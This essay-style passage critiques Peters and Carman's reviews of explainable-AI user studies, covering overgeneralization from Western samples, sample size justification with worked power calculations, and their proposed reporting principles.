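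The second premise rests on the weak tests described above, but the argument does not depend on it. Only 13 of the 206 papers showed any awareness of cultural differences, so at least 62 of the 75 with unrestricted conclusions showed none.

A critic could object to how Peters and Carman read generics. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks do, and "users prefer short explanations" likewise does not mean that every user does. Speakers may also intend a generic to apply only in one setting. Vasil and a coauthor give the example "women have trouble getting tenure in math", which is about women in certain societies. An XAI researcher who writes "users" may mean only the users of one system in one market.

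This objection weakens the claim that such papers describe all of humanity, but does less to excuse them, because a Western sample alone cannot support a claim about most people either. Readers may also miss a restriction the author intended. In research on psychology papers, DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found that people judged generic statements more generalizable than qualified ones, though only in some circumstances. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and large language models interpret generics differently. A phrase that is harmless among specialists could therefore mislead a developer who reads only the abstract.

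Another doubt is that researchers who do not mention culture in a paper may still have thought about it. *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025) quotes eye-tracking researchers whose statements suggest that some researchers know they are making an assumption. One said, "We do assume that future participants behave similarly to our tested sample", but added that they may not. Researchers can also leave out details from general habit. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that 61 did not report participants' ages and 65 did not report their gender. It would be rash to conclude that all those researchers thought age and gender irrelevant.

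Peters and Carman have a good answer to this, because they define a hasty generalization by the support given in the paper. A researcher who considered cultural differences but left them out of the paper has still given readers no grounds for the broader claim. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what researchers write than of what they think.

Their definition also doesn't specify how much a researcher has to justify. Any sample differs from the rest of humanity in more ways than a paper can discuss, so researchers need to address culture only if there is some reason to expect it to affect the result. The psychology that Peters and Carman cite provides such a reason for claims about which explanations people prefer. It provides less reason to doubt another of their examples, the finding by Warren and colleagues (2022) that users understand explanations more readily when they refer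 to categories rather than continuous quantities. That finding might vary with schooling or familiarity with numbers, but research on whether people explain behaviour by motives or by circumstances does not suggest that it would.

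## Sample sizes and the proposed rules for better studies

Before Peters and Carman looked at where participants came from, they examined how many people took part in XAI user studies and whether researchers justified that number. Their 2023 review covers 220 papers, of which 126 are quantitative, 27 qualitative and 67 mixed-methods. It overlaps heavily with their 2024 review, so the shares of unrestricted conclusions in the two are, as expected, similar (68% and 70%).

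### Justifying a sample size

Peters and Carman counted a sample size as justified if the researchers had done anything before collecting data to make sure they tested enough people. They accepted four kinds of reason:

- A power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.
- A heuristic, such as a published guideline, a rule of thumb or the sample size of similar studies.
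- A practical limit, such as a small budget or a shortage of suitable participants.
- Saturation, the point in interview research at which further interviews produce no new ideas.

The list could also include three approaches from Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* (2022): testing almost the whole population, aiming for a chosen accuracy, and openly admitting that the sample size has no justification.

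Suppose a bank wants to know which of two refusal notices is clearer. It shows each notice to a separate group, and people rate it from 1 to 7. The researchers first set the risk of a false positive, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%. They then choose the smallest difference they want to detect, d, measured in standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, d = 0.5 means a difference of 0.75 points. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

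n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to a 5% error level and 80% power. For a medium effect (d = 0.5) the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction raises this to 64. For a small effect (d = 0.2) it gives 393. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

Small effects may well be typical. According to *How big a sample do I need?*, a book chapter on statistical power, even effective educational and therapeutic interventions rarely have effects above 0.3 or 0.4. If explanation designs differ by similar amounts, the bank needs between 100 and 175 people per group. It would need fewer if everyone rated both notices. About 34 people in total would then be enough to detect a medium effect, if the two ratings correlate at 0.5.

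A sample can also be too large. With 10,000 people per group, the bank would have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result from a difference of 0.06 points, which is too small to matter to any applicant.

### What the 220 papers reported

Peters and Carman found no justification of the sample size in 194 of the papers (88.2%). None of the 27 qualitative papers had one. This may be partly because the review counted only steps taken before data collection, while interviewers often recognise saturation only once they are collecting data.

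Of the 126 quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman then describe these papers as giving no justification for their sample size, which doesn't follow, because some could have used a heuristic or cited a practical limit. Only 26 papers in the whole review justified their sample size, and 15 of those were quantitative papers with a power analysis. If the other 11 were also quantitative, 79% of quantitative papers gave no justification, not 88%, which is still a large majority. Only 11 of the 220 papers reviewed described themselves as preliminary or exploratory, and a power analysis might be excessive for such work.

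Papers that justified their sample size had significantly larger samples (p = .009). A randomly chosen paper with a justification would have a larger sample than a randomly chosen paper without one about 66% of the time. But the comparison included the qualitative papers, which typically test few people, and none of them gave a justification. It therefore does not show that requiring researchers to justify their sample sizes would lead them to recruit more people.

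Peters and Carman found unrestricted conclusions in 150 papers (68.2%), 127 of which had no sample size justification. They conclude that the researchers in these 127 cases overgeneralized, because they made broad claims without considering whether their samples were large enough to support them. However, unrestricted conclusions were more common in papers with a justification (23 of 26, or 88%) than in papers without one (127 of 194, or 65%). The type of study may explain some of this difference, because 79% of quantitative papers had unrestricted conclusions, compared with 54% of the others. Either way, the data give no reason to expect that a rule about sample size would lead researchers to restrict their conclusions.

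Peters and Carman also checked whether researchers had asked participants about their technical background. Of the 152 papers whose intended users were lay people, 107 gave no sign of this. Earlier studies had found that people with experience in AI or computer science respond differently to explanations. Programmers on a crowdsourcing site may already know how to read importance scores, so their success with a loan refusal notice is weak evidence of how well ordinary borrowers would understand it. Still, 84 of the 107 papers drew unrestricted conclusions.

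### Did broader claims go with larger samples?

Peters and Carman reasoned that if researchers matched their claims to their evidence, papers with broader conclusions should have larger samples. Among the quantitative papers, they found no significant difference in sample size (p = .061) and inferred that many of the broad conclusions had too little support. The difference became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed.

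| | All quantitative papers | Peer-reviewed only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted papers | 99 | 94 |
| Restricted papers | 27 | 23 |
| Chance that a random unrestricted paper has a larger sample than a random restricted one | 62% | 65% |
| Correlation (r) | .168 | .205 |
| 95% confidence interval | −.013 to .337 | .019 to .377 |
| p-value | .061 | .027 |

The two columns differ by nine papers. Leaving those papers out moved the p-value across the 5% threshold but hardly changed the correlation. Both columns suggest a weak tendency for researchers who made broader claims to have tested more people. In their 2024 paper, Peters and Carman describe the scope of conclusions as "only poorly correlated" with sample size, which is more accurate than the phrase "no evidence" in the 2023 abstract.

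The test also had low power. With only 27 restricted papers, it had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a medium effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that researchers ignore sample size when they generalize.

Peters and Carman kept the full set because they wanted to study researchers' general tendency to extrapolate, and peer review might change what authors write. That is a good reason to include preprints, and dropping them after seeing the results would have been worse. But it doesn't justify resting an argument on p = .061 when nearly the same data give p = .027. Their practical worry is that developers and policymakers will rely on overstated findings, and the peer-reviewed papers are at least as relevant to that worry. They report the p = .027 result only among the limitations and in an appendix.

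That appendix contains two mistakes in the accepted draft, both of which also appear in an earlier draft. One line says 36 peer-reviewed papers had a sample size justification, although only 26 papers in the full set had one. Another swaps the labels, so that 181 papers appear to have a justification and 25 appear to lack one, which would reverse the finding that papers with a justification had larger samples. The correct figures must be 25 with a justification and 181 (87.9%) without, which fits the main results. The main text also describes the rise from 46 papers in 2020 to 84 in 2021 as almost 50%, when it was 83%. None of these errors affects the conclusions.

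More basically, a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Suppose 70% of Americans and 50% of Indians prefer a short refusal notice. A random sample of 100 Americans would estimate the American figure to within about nine percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 to within one. Both estimates would be about 20 points too high for India, and adding more Americans would not fix that.

Peters and Carman acknowledge that a large sample may be too uniform to represent a population. Yet in their test they use sample size as a sign of how broad a claim the evidence can support. That works only if researchers select participants at random from the target population, and crowdsourcing sites supply volunteers. So even a strong correlation would not have shown that the broad claims were justified. A power analysis has the same limit, since it gives the number of people needed to detect a difference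 but not the populations in which the difference holds.

### The three principles of 2023

Peters and Carman propose that AI journals require authors to justify their sample sizes, where feasible with a power analysis. This would discourage studies too small to detect the effects they test for. It would also help readers interpret a null result, because they could see how large an effect the study might have missed. The main difficulty is recruitment. A team that wants to detect a small effect instead of a medium one needs 786 people instead of 128, and if the intended users are radiologists, it may be unable to recruit that many. Researchers could also easily cheat by deciding how many people they can afford to recruit and then assuming an effect large enough to justify that number. It would be more honest to take Lakens's option of openly admitting that the sample size has no justification.

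A strict rule could also backfire by leading researchers to skip user studies, which are already rare. Suh and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of XAI papers report any human evaluation. However, the words "where feasible" leave room for small early studies.

Their second principle is that researchers should report participants' relevant background, above all their experience with AI and computing, and justify which other characteristics they control for. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to follow, since a few extra questions would show whether participants in a "lay" sample were lay people. Controlling for every characteristic would be a mistake, however, because each added variable can lower a study's power. Researchers who choose their controls after seeing the data can also pick the ones that produce a significant result.

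Under the third principle, on generalization, authors would include a constraints-on-generality statement, which names the population a result should hold for and explains why. Peters and Carman also suggest a checklist reminding authors to add qualifiers such as "U.S. users" and to consider reporting results in the past tense. They ask journals to reconsider their preference for condensed formats, since authors short of space tend to cut qualifiers first.

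The past tense alone does little to limit a claim to the people studied. A developer who reads "users preferred short explanations" will probably draw the same lesson as from "users prefer short explanations", and researchers can use the past tense without having thought about anyone outside their sample. Peters and Carman also rewrite the sentence about users' interest in solutions to errors inconsistently. The 2024 paper changes only the tense, while the 2023 paper also replaces "users" with "many participants". Another 2023 rewrite replaces "human understanding" with "many people's understanding", which still doesn't specify which people.

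Authors have to do more to write a constraints-on-generality statement. If a team writes that its result should hold for American adults who use online banking, because the notice relies on terms they know from their accounts, another team can test that claim on people who don't bank online. But authors could instead paste in a sentence saying that results may not generalize to other populations, which is uninformative because it is true of every study.

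### The additions of 2024

In the 2024 paper, Peters and Carman recommend that authors either report participants' cultural background or include a constraints-on-generality statement. They would do better to ask for both, because a paper that reports an all-American sample and then describes what "users" want would satisfy the first option but still make the hasty generalization they object to.

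To reach more varied participants, Peters and Carman recommend replacing Mechanical Turk with the recruitment site Prolific or with LabintheWild, a platform built to reduce dependence on WEIRD samples. Only 19 of the 206 papers in the 2024 review had used Prolific. They cite a 2017 comparison in which Prolific's participants were more diverse, more attentive and less dishonest. Switching sites is easy, but researchers still have to recruit in several countries and translate their materials. Because no website will reach people without internet access, Peters and Carman also want researchers to keep recruiting offline.

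The bigger obstacle is the number of people needed. To test the prediction about internalist and externalist explanations, researchers would need four groups, one for each type of explanation in each of two cultures. They would then compare the size of the preference across the two cultures. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two preferences, they would need about 126 people per group, or 504 in total, which is four times as many as they would need to detect a medium difference between two notices in one country. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need more than 3,000 people in total.

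Such a study also needs a way to measure culture. The best-known questionnaire, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, originally had 126 questions, so Peters and Carman suggest adapting only the items on individualism and collectivism. They note that critics accuse Hofstede of overgeneralizing about nations. They prefer to avoid any single definition of culture and record each participant's nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and answers to the relevant Hofstede items. A regression would then show which of these measures best predicts people's responses when the others are held constant.

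This is a clear improvement on labelling people by country. It could show, for example, that a Korean migrant in Chicago responds like other Chicagoans, or that the language of the notice matters more than nationality. But nationality, residence and language usually coincide, so a regression can separate their effects only if the sample includes enough people for whom they differ, such as migrants. Testing five measures also raises the risk of a false positive. If none mattered and they were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one reached significance. Researchers should therefore confirm the strongest predictor in a new sample before designing anything around it.

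Peters and Carman also call for culturally more diverse reviewers at AI journals, public reviews at conferences, and collaboration with researchers or participants from different cultures. A colleague in Nairobi might notice that a refusal notice mentions a kind of bank account few people there have, a problem no statistical rule would catch. The case for diverse reviewers is weaker because reviewing puts more work on researchers outside the West, and researchers who study non-Western samples also overgeneralize, as the 2024 review found. Reviewers from more countries may ask why a study tested only Americans, but they will not necessarily object when its conclusions refer simply to "users".

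### Signs of uptake

Before Peters and Carman wrote, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) had drawn practical guidelines for XAI user studies from a review of studies at leading conferences. Peters and Carman report that many social science journals already required researchers to justify their sample sizes by 2023, so the rule is workable in neighbouring fields.

Samples in later reviews are still small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers 121 studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants, with a mean of 95. Of these studies, 81 had fewer than 100 participants, and only 34 reported what participants knew about AI. A team that splits 95 people into two groups has about a 67% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 16% chance of detecting a small one, though the 20 qualitative studies don't need that kind of statistical power. The review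 cannot show whether researchers ignored Peters and Carman's advice, because its searches took place in September 2023 and January 2024, and their paper came out in the last 2023 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

The same is true of a newer review, *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which collected 330 design principles from 35 papers, all from before November 2023. Twenty-three of the papers presented their principles as applying beyond the setting they had studied, for instance beyond healthcare. These claims are about applications, not cultures, but they show how quickly a finding from one user study becomes general advice. Hughes and colleagues sorted the principles into 43 categories, none of which names culture, and did not tally how many people the underlying studies had tested or where they lived.

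Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. They report that most lacked a discussion of limitations, where readers would expect to learn whom a result applies to. Most also gave too little detail for others to repeat the studies, and participants were often unlike real users. Like Peters and Carman, they call for higher standards. Their analysis is evidence that the problem continues and that agreement about it is growing, but it does not track sample size justifications over time.

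Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that participants in a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, developed reusable experiment designs for evaluating explanations. If teams in several countries used the same design, they could compare their results directly and share the cost of a large sample.

None of these works identifies an AI journal or conference that has adopted the rules Peters and Carman proposed. Someone would have to apply the same coding to user studies designed since 2024 to find out whether researchers have changed their habits anyway.
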